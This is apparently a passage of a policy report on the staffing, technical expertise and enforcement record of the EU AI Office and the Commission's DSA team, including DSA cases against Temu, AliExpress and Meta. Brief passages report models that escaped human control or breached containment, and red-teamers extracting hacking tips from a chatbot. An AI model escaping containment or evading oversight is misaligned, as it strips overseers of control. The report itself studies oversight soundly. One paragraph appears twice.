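(34 × 249,969 + 92 × 135,293 + 12 × 139,158) ÷ 138 ≈ 164,000 euros

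A team of 160 would therefore cost about 26 million euros a year. The 71 people already in place account for nearly 12 million of that, so the additional cost would be less than 15 million. The same method, with 2025 unit costs, comes within 1 percent of what the Commission spent on DSA staff that year, so the estimate should be about right as long as pay stays on the normal scales.

If all 160 staff were officials or temporary agents, the cost would rise to 40 million euros, and if all were contract agents, it would fall to about 22 million. In 2025, the DSA team also spent slightly more on operations than on staff. An AI Office that did the same would need over 50 million euros in total, and possibly more, since testing advanced models takes a lot of computing power and expensive contractors. Even that would be less than the 58.5 million that the Commission expects to spend on DSA supervision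 in 2027. The cost may still be awkward for a team without its own income, but the EU could probably afford it.

### The extra work from the AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for supervising many finished AI systems as well as models. ChatGPT is one example, because OpenAI also made its underlying model. A shopping assistant on a very large online marketplace would be another, even if a different company made the assistant's model. National authorities would otherwise have supervised most of these systems.

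*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 6 November 2025 that the Office planned to hire another 53 people for this work and for a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies test new systems under supervision. The Commission's proposal, published two weeks later, also estimated the need at 53 full-time equivalents, but only 38 of them were to be new. The other 15 were to come from the Office's existing staff.

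The 15 are five contract agents with legal and procedural expertise, five officials, three contract agents for the sandbox, and two people to manage IT tools. In the same document, the European Commission wrote that the AI Office's staff were already "fully allocated" to implementing the AI Act. Moving 15 of them to new tasks would slow their existing work. If most of the 15 come from the two enforcement units, those units could lose up to a fifth of their capacity for their original work.

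The Office's many new tasks include examining technical documentation, training data and sometimes source code, overseeing tests in real-world conditions, handling complaints and serious incidents, and imposing penalties. The Office must also check systems that providers have classed as not high-risk, which again raises the problem of reviewing a firm's own analysis. If the 53 FTEs were spread evenly over the 26 designated services and ten model providers, each service or provider would get about 1.5, and a single large platform may run dozens of AI systems.

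The Commission has a reasonable argument for taking on this work. People who have already evaluated a model should understand the products built on it faster than a national authority starting from nothing, and what they learn from the products may help them evaluate the next model. National authorities would also have had to compete for the same few specialists. The AI Office can therefore probably do the job with fewer people than 27 national authorities would need. But the member states benefit more from this than the Office does, because the Office still ends up with more work per person.

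In the proposal, the Commission also described existing staff levels as "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". In November 2025, it thought it had enough people to supervise models but not to take on additional work. Pour Demain disagrees that it had enough even for supervising models. Under the heading of lessons from similar experiences, the Commission cited DSA enforcement and recommended clear procedures and close cooperation with national authorities. It did not mention late recruitment, although it had admitted to that problem a few months earlier.

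Recruitment for the Omnibus is already behind the original plan. The Commission had budgeted for the new staff to work for half of 2026. The Office's exclusive responsibility for these systems took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but Politis expects the posts to become available only during 2027. The delay is less serious because the high-risk rules were postponed, so much of the work has not started. However, other duties already apply. Chatbots have had to identify themselves as machines since August 2026, and providers of older systems had until 2 December to label AI-generated content. A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material also took effect on 2 December. Until the new staff arrive, the AI Office has to enforce these rules with people who were already supposed to be fully occupied.

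## Technical expertise inside and outside the two teams

A regulator can challenge a firm's technical analysis by looking for faults in the method or by redoing the work to see whether it gets the same result. One good specialist can often check the method in a week, but redoing the work takes engineers, computing power, access to the firm's data or model, and far more time. With its own specialists and its scientific panel, the AI Office can probably criticise providers' methods fairly well, but it cannot yet repeat many of their tests.

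### The specialists already in place

The Commission has not published how many people in either team could redo a firm's analysis. It lists data scientists and technology specialists among the 80 people it recruited for the DSA team in 2025, but does not say how many. It also took on 12 agency workers, some for data science. It spent only about 40,000 euros on training officers in the technical monitoring of platforms, roughly 300 euros per full-time equivalent, so the team depends heavily on skills its staff already had when they joined.

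The AI Office's numbers are a little clearer. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the 40 or so people in the AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, which would mean about 20 to 40 technical staff. This fits Transformer's report that the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the Office in two rounds in March and July 2024, though some of them may work in other units. With ten providers to supervise, the unit would have two to four technical people for each, which is enough to read a Model Report critically. But the New York Times concluded in September 2026, in an article that Uuk summarises, that the Office was still building the technical know-how it needed for enforcement.

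### Why specialists are hard to hire

Few people can test an advanced AI model well, and most of them learned how at an AI company, a leading university or a small specialist organisation. The Commission's hiring rules and practices further reduce the number of candidates in five ways.

First, Commission staff have to be EU citizens, which excludes American, Indian, Chinese and, since Brexit, British researchers, even those already living in Paris or Berlin. Siddhi Pal, who works on AI policy at the think tank interface, told Transformer that very few AI specialists have a European nationality.

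Pay is the obstacle people mention most. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, thinks the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, says the pay scales are rigid, so a manager who finds the ideal candidate has little room to offer more.

Pal said that sought-after European specialists often move to the United States or choose a European city with a strong AI industry, such as London, Paris or Amsterdam. In Brussels, they would find fewer colleagues in their field and fewer employers to move to later.

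Many of the jobs are also temporary. Two thirds of the DSA team's FTEs are contract agents, and the AI Office very likely hires many of its specialists on similar terms. This may matter less in the AI industry, where people change jobs often and some would happily spend a few years in government. But a temporary contract is unattractive to someone who would have to move a family to Belgium.

Finally, selection takes months, and good candidates rarely stay available that long. The delay does the most damage at the end of the process, when the Commission can lose people who have the required nationality, accept the pay and are willing to move.

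If each of these obstacles put off half of the candidates who had got past the others, about 3 in 100 would remain. The real figure is unknown, and the obstacles overlap, since someone who dislikes the salary may also dislike Brussels. Still, removing any one obstacle would probably help quite a lot. EU staff law sets the pay scales and the citizenship rule, so the Commission cannot easily change those by itself. It has much more control over how long selection takes.

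The AI Office has recruited some very good people, including the AI safety unit's early hires from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. It has had more trouble hiring such people in large numbers and filling its most senior technical posts.

### Nineteen months to appoint a scientific adviser

The Commission already planned for the AI Office to have a lead scientific adviser when it presented the Office's structure on 29 May 2024 (Euronews, 2024). Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that only two leading posts were still vacant three weeks later, those of the scientific adviser and the head of the AI safety unit. Of the leading posts, these two most needed technical knowledge.

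While the Office was still new, the Commission looked for a lead scientific adviser among its own officials, MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that this was a mistake. They doubted that any internal official had the credentials. They also expected the adviser to have a strong influence on hiring, and argued that the Office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified leader. They wanted the Commission to invite world-class researchers to apply.

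Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that this was a mistake. They doubted that any internal official had the credentials. They expected the adviser to have a strong influence on hiring, and argued that the Office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified leader. They wanted the Commission to invite world-class researchers to apply.

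A year after the deadline, the scientific adviser post was still empty, but the AI safety unit got a head in December 2025 after about 18 months without one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, described the new head as having two decades of experience in digital policy. That background is reasonable for getting decisions through the Commission, but it made a strong scientific adviser more necessary.

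At the end of July 2026, days before the Office's powers took effect, the European Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate. The announcement came about 19 months after applications for the post closed and 26 months after the Office's launch. Abate is a professor of computer science at Oxford who has a doctorate from Berkeley and did research at Stanford, so he is the kind of outside scientist Petropoulos and Reddel had asked for. ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, noted that the Commission had also recently appointed him to its scientific panel.

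Although the result was good, the delay left the Office without an adviser while it oversaw the drafting of the Code of Practice, hired many of its technical staff and prepared the rules for evaluating models. The adviser should have helped with all three. But a single senior appointment is weak evidence about recruitment in general, because such posts attract more internal politics than engineering jobs. The two rounds of 2024 suggest that the Commission can hire technical staff faster when it recruits them in groups.

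### The British comparison

The UK government's AI Security Institute has hired quickly. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. It now reports more than 100 technical staff, though 250 still seems to be the latest published total. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave a figure of roughly 100 employees in May, which probably includes only technical staff. On these figures, the institute has two and a half to five times as many technical staff as the EU's AI safety unit.

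| | AI Office | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | About 20 to 40 in the AI safety unit | More than 100 |
| Advertised pay | $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | £65,000–145,000, or about $87,000–195,000, taxed normally (2026) |
| Nationality | EU citizens | Any nationality considered |
| Place of work | Brussels | London, sometimes other British cities |
| Access to models | Compulsory since August 2026 | Voluntary |

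The institute gets around civil service pay with a technical allowance. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from summer 2026, offers up to £145,000, made up of £74,605 in basic pay and an allowance almost as large. That is far more than the AI Office offers before tax, but tax removes much of the difference. At ordinary British rates, someone on £145,000 takes home about £89,000, or roughly $119,000, and the best-paid recruits in Brussels may keep nearly as much. Both salaries are far below what the leading AI companies pay, so pay probably explains less of the British success than people assume.

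Nationality may explain more. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, is American, so the AI Office could not normally hire him. The institute also has a good reputation among researchers, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there, according to The New York Times.

It has its own bureaucratic problems. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that promotion structures are rigid and that slow security clearance can keep recent arrivals out of classified discussions. Applicants for the advertised job also had to complete a screening interview, a take-home test and three more interviews.

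The institute has no enforcement duties, so its specialists can spend their time on research and testing, while the AI Office's specialists also have to read Model Reports, draft questions to providers and help lawyers build cases. Comparing the number of technical staff therefore understates how far the Office lags behind in testing. In spring 2026, Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later.

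The British model has a serious weakness, though. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) consider the institute highly effective, but point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it depends on the goodwill of AI companies, which it cannot compel to share their models. They believe that its access to models before release has been under threat. The AI Office has the legal power that the institute lacks, and a proposal summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* would combine British-style expertise with European regulatory power. The Office could save money at the start by using the institute's many free testing tools, including its evaluation software, Inspect. These would save engineers time, but the Office would still need to have engineers.

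### What ECAT adds to an investigation

The DSA team's main source of scientific help is ECAT, which provides technical support for investigations and enforcement policy. Suppose a platform claims that its recommender system does not steer teenagers towards videos about extreme dieting. The Commission can demand data and an explanation of the algorithm, but a lawyer alone could do little to work out whether the explanation fits the data. A specialist might check which signals the system uses, examine what it recommended to young users, or set up test accounts and record what appears.

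ECAT received 1 million euros in 2025, a little over 2 percent of the 42.6 million spent on DSA supervision. At the average cost of a DSA supervisor, that would pay for six or seven people, which seems very few for the scientific work of supervising 24 services.

The budget line may understate ECAT's contribution, because it covers what the DSA team paid from platforms' fees, and the Joint Research Centre may pay for some of ECAT's staff and equipment from its own budget. The line also doesn't show how many people worked on investigations, which cases they worked on, or whether their analysis ever changed the outcome, so critics cannot infer from 1 million euros that ECAT is marginal. ECAT's existence doesn't prove that the Commission checks platforms' claims thoroughly either, and it would help if the Commission published the number of cases in which ECAT reproduced or contradicted a platform's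 analysis.

One clear strength of ECAT is that it is part of the Commission, so its specialists can work on a case for months and handle confidential material without a new contract for each task.

### Who sits on the scientific panel

The AI Office's scientific panel is a more visible source of help. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. Its members develop methods for testing models, advise on which models pose systemic risk and warn the Office about dangers. They can also help national authorities, so the AI Office has to share them with 27 countries.

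The Commission invited applications for a scientific panel until 14 September 2025 and appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026, more than eight months later. In its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the Commission asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, cyber offence, the security of AI companies and the measurement of computing power.

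At least four fifths of the panel's members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The remaining places let the European Commission consult people it could not employ. Of the 60 members on the Commission's list, 11 come from outside these countries, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and two Americans. All 27 EU member states are represented. This may have left the panel with less expertise, since good AI safety researchers are not spread evenly across Europe, but the Commission could have left out any country that had no suitable applicant.

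Panel members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew, and most have academic jobs. They have no fixed number of working days, but they have to attend meetings regularly, comment on documents and put in whatever effort their tasks require. The Commission pays them only when it appoints them to lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office has requested. Otherwise they get travel expenses and sometimes subsistence. Members who investigate a danger on their own initiative therefore do it unpaid, although independent warnings are a large part of the reason for having a panel.

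The rules on conflicts of interest are fairly strict. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare relevant jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, as well as current investments and relevant interests of close relatives. Past work for an AI company does not disqualify anyone, which is sensible, because people who have worked at a company know best where its analysis is likely to be weak. But AI companies often pay outside specialists to test their models, so the ban on current contracts will exclude some of the most experienced testers.

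Abate was still on the list of members in early November. The list may be out of date. Or the rules may allow this, since they require independence from AI providers but not from the Commission. But it would be odd for the Office's adviser to vote on warnings that the Office then has to assess.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning under Article 90 of the AI Act. It works like this:

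1. Members suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic risk class. They can start preparing an alert without asking the AI Office.
2. If they need information from the provider, the member leading the task can ask the AI Office to demand it, provided that a third of the panel (20 members) agrees. The Office decides within two weeks and may refuse. Only the members assigned to the task can see what the provider sends.
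3. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, so at least 31 of the 60 have to support it.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, with the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and its reasons.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, demand measures or close the alert. The two weeks begin only once the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more details.
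6. If the Office decides to act, it first informs the board of member state representatives. Three panel members then advise the Commission on what to do.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk. That classification carries heavier duties.

The AI Office does not have to follow the panel, but it must give the panel a decision within two weeks. The DSA gives outside scientists no comparable right. The panel's weak point is getting information, because the Commission appoints the member who leads a task and the AI Office decides whether that member's request for information is justified. A panel that suspected the Office of ignoring a danger would therefore need the Office's help to find out more.

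### Whether part-time advisers can rerun a test

The panel first met in summer 2026 and held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October about models that had escaped human control and the difficulty of monitoring them. Members then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked both companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

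These are good questions. Asking for every case, for example, makes it harder for a company to report only the incidents that are already public. Outside experts can give this sort of help quickly, and the questions reached the companies within about six weeks of the special meeting. At the regular meeting on 23 November, the first in person, panel members were still deciding what to work on in areas such as evaluations, cyber risk and biological weapons. The Commission has not announced any qualified alert, but that is weak evidence of how willing the panel is to issue one, since the AI Office already knew about the summer's incidents and was pursuing them.

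The panel gives the AI Office a standing group of independent scientists who can criticise a firm's method and formally warn the regulator. The DSA team had no such group. The panel's 60 members also cover more subjects than the AI safety unit could. If a provider concluded that its model was no use to hackers because the model had failed a set of hacking tasks, a panel member could point out that the testers had allowed too few attempts or had not given the model the right software.

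Someone would have to run the tasks again, however, to find out whether the conclusion was wrong. The law lets the Commission appoint individual panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it must then take them off any panel task on which the appointment could compromise their independence. The practical obstacles are greater than the legal ones. Testing an advanced model properly takes a secure set-up, a lot of computing power and several people working full time. Panel members have other jobs, and they may not delegate their panel duties, so a professor cannot pass the work to a research group.

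The DSA team's arrangement may be better for this kind of work, because ECAT's specialists are Commission staff and do not have to fit an investigation around their teaching. The AI Office would need its own engineers or paid contractors to repeat a provider's tests. The panel could still save them a lot of time by identifying the few results in a long Model Report that most need checking.

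## How the Commission has contested platforms' own risk assessments

By July 2026 the DSA enforcement team had fined two platforms for poor risk assessments, the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress. The cases took 19 and 28 months. The team can therefore reject a platform's own analysis and fine the platform, which was uncertain a year earlier. But both cases concerned fairly concrete questions, such as whether the products on sale were safe. The team's published findings on subtler risks, such as addictive design, are still preliminary.

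### One fine by the end of 2025

The Commission opened 19 formal proceedings under the DSA between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to its accounts for 2025. By then, they had led to one fine, of 120 million euros, against the social network X in December 2025. Jahangir notes in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026) that X was fined for transparency failures, not for its risk assessment. More than two years after the first platforms had to assess their systemic risks, the Commission had not fined any of them for a poor assessment.

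Enforcement sped up in 2026. In January the Commission opened a case against X over its AI chatbot, Grok, and the spread of manipulated sexual images. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design, against Meta over children under 13, and against four pornography sites. The Commission fined Temu in May and AliExpress in July. According to *European Commission imposes fine of 550 million euros on AliExpress*, by the Dutch regulator ACM, the AliExpress fine was the third under the DSA and brought the total to 870 million euros. In November and early December the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Temu, TikTok and Meta.

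### How the Commission caught Temu

BEUC, which represents consumer groups across Europe, complained to the Commission in May 2024 about Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace where a very large number of traders sell cheap goods. The Commission sent Temu formal requests for information on 28 June and 11 October 2024 and opened proceedings on 31 October. It issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and fined Temu 200 million euros on 28 May 2026, 19 months after opening the case and two years after the complaint.

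The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in Temu's risk assessment of 2024:

1. Temu relied on general information about online shopping and not on evidence about its own service.
2. It seriously underestimated how often consumers in the EU were likely to come across illegal products.
3. It did not properly assess how its own design could spread those products, for example through its recommender system or through influencers who earn commission on sales.

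An official could find the first fault mainly by reading the document carefully, but finding the second required outside evidence. An independent testing organisation did mystery shopping for the Commission, buying products as an ordinary customer would and then testing them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high risks, because they contained too much of a harmful chemical or had small parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities, which check imports and goods on sale, also had data showing high rates of illegal products in the categories tested.

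This was a clever way to challenge a platform because the Commission did not need Temu's cooperation or data. The Commission also had help from BEUC. Jahangir reports that BEUC published its own tests in February 2025, which found that toys from Temu contained phthalates, chemicals that can harm fertility, at up to 240 times the legal limit.

The Commission announced the results of its Temu tests without percentages or sample sizes, and investigators looking for problems will sensibly choose categories where they expect to find them. The tests show that Temu underestimated the danger from chargers and baby toys, but not what share of all products on Temu is illegal. The Commission did not need to know that share to prove its case.

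The third fault was that Temu had not properly examined its recommender system. The Commission could establish this without working out how many illegal products the system had actually promoted. That count would have been much harder, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the Commission completed it. The finding still matters because, as Utrecht University influencer marketing researcher Catalina Goanta told Jahangir, the Commission had never before treated influencer marketing as a possible source of systemic risk.

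### Temu's reply and its action plan

Temu called the fine disproportionate. A spokesperson told Jahangir that the decision concerned the company's first DSA assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect the current state of its systems. This objection has some merit, because the faults the Commission listed were all in the 2024 document, which was nearly two years old by the time of the fine. But the Commission had also read an interim assessment from 2025 and relied on it in the decision.

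Any firm can use this defence when a case takes longer than the gap between two assessments. A new assessment is due every year, so a regulator that needs 19 months will always rule on an old one.

Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit an action plan. The board of national regulators then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission another month to decide. The Commission accepted the plan on 26 October, almost exactly on schedule. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu promised a risk analysis specific to its platform and reliable metrics to show whether its precautions work. It also promised to examine the limits of its content moderation, the effect of its recommender systems, and how sellers manipulate its features to promote illegal goods.

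The plan mostly commits Temu to doing the analysis it should have done in 2024. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026, so the Commission should receive it by about the end of February 2027. If all goes well, the Commission will have an adequate risk assessment from Temu about 28 months after it opened the case.

On 17 November 2026, three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's precautions against unsafe products were also inadequate. According to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026), Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often does not check those it receives. It labels toys, electronics and cosmetics as high risk but does not prioritise them in physical checks. The number of human moderators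 has not kept up with the number of listings, and a trader who loses one shop can keep selling through another.

These findings are provisional, and Temu may rebut some of them. If they hold up, they will weaken its claim that it had already dealt with the problems. When the Commission imposed the fine, three other parts of the original investigation were still open: addictive design, the transparency of recommendations and researchers' access to data.

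### AliExpress: commitments first, then a larger fine

The Commission opened its case against Alibaba's AliExpress in March 2024, according to Black Belt News Network's *China's AliExpress risks fine for breaching EU illegal product rules*. In June 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings on the sale of illegal products, and AliExpress settled another part of the case with binding commitments on risk management, advertising transparency and its affiliate programme. A monitoring trustee oversees these commitments.

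Those findings led to a fine of €550 million on 20 July 2026, the largest under the DSA at that point. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites both a poor risk assessment and a failure to reduce the risk. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU Commission fines AliExpress 550 million* (2026) adds that the company relied on a single quantitative metric and did not assess its promotion system.

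The Commission's criticism of AliExpress's moderation staffing goes further than anything in the first Temu decision. The Commission had to examine how the company's moderation worked and compare the workload with the available staff, probably using the company's own figures. A critic of the DSA team would want officials to show when a company's claims about its internal capacity are wrong, and this comes closer to that.

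AliExpress plans to appeal. It calls the fine disproportionate and says the Commission overlooked its improvements and voluntary commitments, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026). Until the EU's courts rule on a case like this, nobody can be sure how much the Commission can demand of a platform's risk analysis.

### Meta and four reports on the same scam risk

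The case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram has moved much more slowly. The Commission opened it in April 2024, six months before the Temu case, but did not issue preliminary findings until 3 December 2026. Meta can now read the investigation file and reply. In the two marketplace cases, the Commission took 10 and 13 months to move from preliminary findings to a decision. At that pace, it would decide the Meta case between October 2027 and January 2028, about three and a half years after opening it.

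The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accuses Meta of failing to assess properly how likely and how severe the risk of scams was. The Commission thinks Meta did not sufficiently assess the familiar trick of using AI to fake a public figure who seems to have grown rich from an investment, or similar tactics. It also thinks Meta did too little to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. Millions of these advertisements appeared billions of times on EU users' screens.

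The most damaging point is that the risk Meta identified stayed largely unchanged across its first four annual reports. A platform can explain one bad year, but if the risk is the same after four rounds of analysis and precautions, either the analysis or the precautions are not working.

The same fact is awkward for the Commission, which received all four reports. It needed no special access or data scientists to see that the risk had barely changed, because comparing the reports was enough. The pattern should have been visible by the third report at the latest. The Commission may well have noticed it then and spent the remaining time gathering proof, but Meta's users did not benefit from that in the meantime.

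Outsiders contributed much of the evidence here too. The Commission used public sources, Meta's answers to its requests, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. BEUC also ran its own test in 2026. According to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #9*, consumer groups reported 893 fraudulent advertisements on Meta, TikTok and Google in 13 countries. Google removed 60 percent of the advertisements reported to it and TikTok 21 percent, while Meta rejected nearly 43 percent of the reports. The groups chose the advertisements themselves, so these percentages are weak evidence about scam advertising as a whole, but such a test is an inexpensive way to check what happens when a user complains.

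### The harder cases

Preliminary findings on addictive design probably test the DSA team's expertise more than any case about chargers does. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, first at TikTok and then, in July 2026, at Facebook and Instagram. To prove that these features harm people, the Commission has to make claims about the behaviour and health of millions of users, and the platforms employ people who can produce a rival analysis. Neither case has yet shown whether the Commission's reasoning will withstand a determined challenge.

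The findings on children under 13 are somewhat easier to make. Sarah K notes that the Commission described Meta's assessment as "incomplete and arbitrary" because the company had not adequately considered outside evidence about how many young children use Facebook and Instagram. An official who knows the published research well can make that criticism without access to Meta's systems.

Sorted by the work needed to spot them, the main faults look like this:

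| Fault in the firm's analysis | Platform | What it probably took to find it |
|---|---|---|
| General data about the sector, not the service | Temu | Careful reading |
| No proper analysis of recommendations and influencers | Temu | Careful reading |
| Same risk in four successive reports | Meta | Comparing the reports |
| Outside evidence on young children left out | Meta | Knowledge of published research |
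| Frequency of illegal products underestimated | Temu | Test purchases and official data |
| Too few staff to review products | AliExpress | The company's internal figures |

None of this clearly required the Commission to rerun a platform's algorithm. Its lists of evidence are not exhaustive, and ECAT, its technical centre, may have done more than the announcements reveal. But the public record so far shows that the Commission's team is good at finding gaps and collecting evidence from other sources. There is much less public evidence on whether the team can win a dispute with a platform over the platform's own data.

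Many of the platforms' risk assessments seem poor enough that reading and comparing them will reveal serious faults, and a government department can hire people with those skills. These skills would become less useful if platforms learned to write more convincing assessments without becoming safer.

### What outsiders think of the reports and audits

Researchers and campaigners have been unimpressed by platforms' risk assessment reports since the first ones came out in late 2024. Albert (2024) raised basic problems with that first batch in *DSA risk assessment reports*, written for the DSA Observatory, a research project. It was unclear when platforms had to publish, how much they could redact, and what format they should use.

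Later rounds did not satisfy the critics either. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied the reports from 2023 to 2025 and found five major gaps. In EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), it concluded that the reports were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability as they stood. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil liberties and democracy groups Liberties and EPD, compared the first two published sets on elections and public debate and found no substantive progress in how platforms described or handled those risks. EPD adds that platforms do not name the people they consult or explain whether the advice changed anything, and that outsiders find recommender systems very hard to assess.

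Narrower reviews reach similar conclusions. What To Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026) examined features that let users earn money on platforms, which can reward people for posting harmful material. Platforms had introduced or retired several of these features during the year but still did not adequately assess their risks. In November 2026, BEUC analysed the very large marketplaces' reports and found that Amazon, Shein, Temu and AliExpress were still failing to take proper measures against illegal products, according to its *Commission’s findings on Temu is a first step*.

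These groups campaign for stricter enforcement, so their criticism is to be expected. They also see only the public versions of the risk assessments, and the full versions may be better. But the Commission, which has seen the full versions, raises many of the same complaints in its own findings against Temu, AliExpress and Meta.

The 2026 reports are a little more encouraging. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child protection with the guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, which they had not done the year before. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks, and Google added the danger of people using AI to think about suicide. The guidelines changed what many companies wrote within about a year, which is faster than the cases that led to fines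 for X, Temu and AliExpress. It is less clear whether the companies also changed what they do, because the reports are their own accounts. Meta, for example, stated that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines.

In the same reports, X and TikTok each mentioned a risk but avoided addressing it. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a problem with images made elsewhere, although the Commission was investigating X's own chatbot for producing them. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all of the AI-generated videos on the platform or a small fraction, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the labelling works.

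The audits are surprisingly independent, given that the platforms pay for them. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. But the site did not change its position after the first bad rating. Auditors can point the Commission to possible violations, but the Commission still has to bring the case.

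The Commission's team depends heavily on evidence from consumer groups and researchers, so it has good reason to let them see risk assessments early, but the Commission has not always done so. In September 2024, someone complained to the European Ombudsman after the Commission refused to release a large social media platform's 2023 risk assessment. The Ombudsman found maladministration and closed the case in May 2026 (European Ombudsman, 2026).

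### Why the cases took so long

Some of the delay in enforcement has causes other than a lack of staff, which critics tend to blame. Looking at the stages of each case helps to separate the causes.

| Case | Opened | Months to preliminary findings | Months from findings to decision | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temu, risk assessment | October 2024 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | 15 | 13 | 28 |
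| Temu, precautions | October 2024 | 25 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | 31 | Undecided | Undecided |

After preliminary findings, a firm's rights of defence allow it to study the file and answer in writing, and the Commission has to consult the board of national regulators. This stage took about half of the total time in both finished cases. Part of that was spent on the Commission reading the reply and drafting a decision that could withstand an appeal, which more lawyers might have done faster. The rights of defence at this stage can therefore explain at most half of the total time. The five months between Temu's fine and the acceptance of its action plan consisted almost entirely of fixed deadlines, which extra staff would not have shortened.

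When the Commission opened these cases, nobody had ruled on what a good DSA risk assessment looks like, so officials had to work out the standard at the same time as the companies did. Lewis Silkin and Cyprus Mail both report that the Commission treated the newness of the law as a mitigating factor when it set AliExpress's fine.

If newness were the main problem, later cases should be quicker, but the evidence for that is mixed. The Commission may have become quicker at judging risk assessments, since the Temu decision took nine months less than the AliExpress one, on a similar subject. However, the AliExpress decision also covered the company's precautions, which the Commission left for later in the Temu case. It reached preliminary findings on AliExpress's precautions after 15 months and on Temu's after 25, so there is no sign yet that it has become quicker at judging what platforms do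 about the risks.

Staff shortages are most likely to have caused delay before the preliminary findings, when officials read reports, send questions and collect evidence. The team was short of staff in 2024 and 2025 because recruits arrived late. Even if its 138 full-time equivalents in 2025 had worked only on the 19 proceedings, each case would have had about seven people, and they had many other duties. During the 31 months before its findings on scam advertisements, the Commission was also pursuing Meta over young children and addictive design. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* shows that it also had a case in that period about Meta's systems for reports and complaints. These cases plausibly competed for the same people.

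The Commission's activity rose as its team grew, which also fits this explanation. It imposed one fine in the first 28 months after the platforms' duties began and two more in the next eight. But cases opened in 2024 would probably have reached a decision in 2026 anyway, so the extra staff may not have caused the increase.

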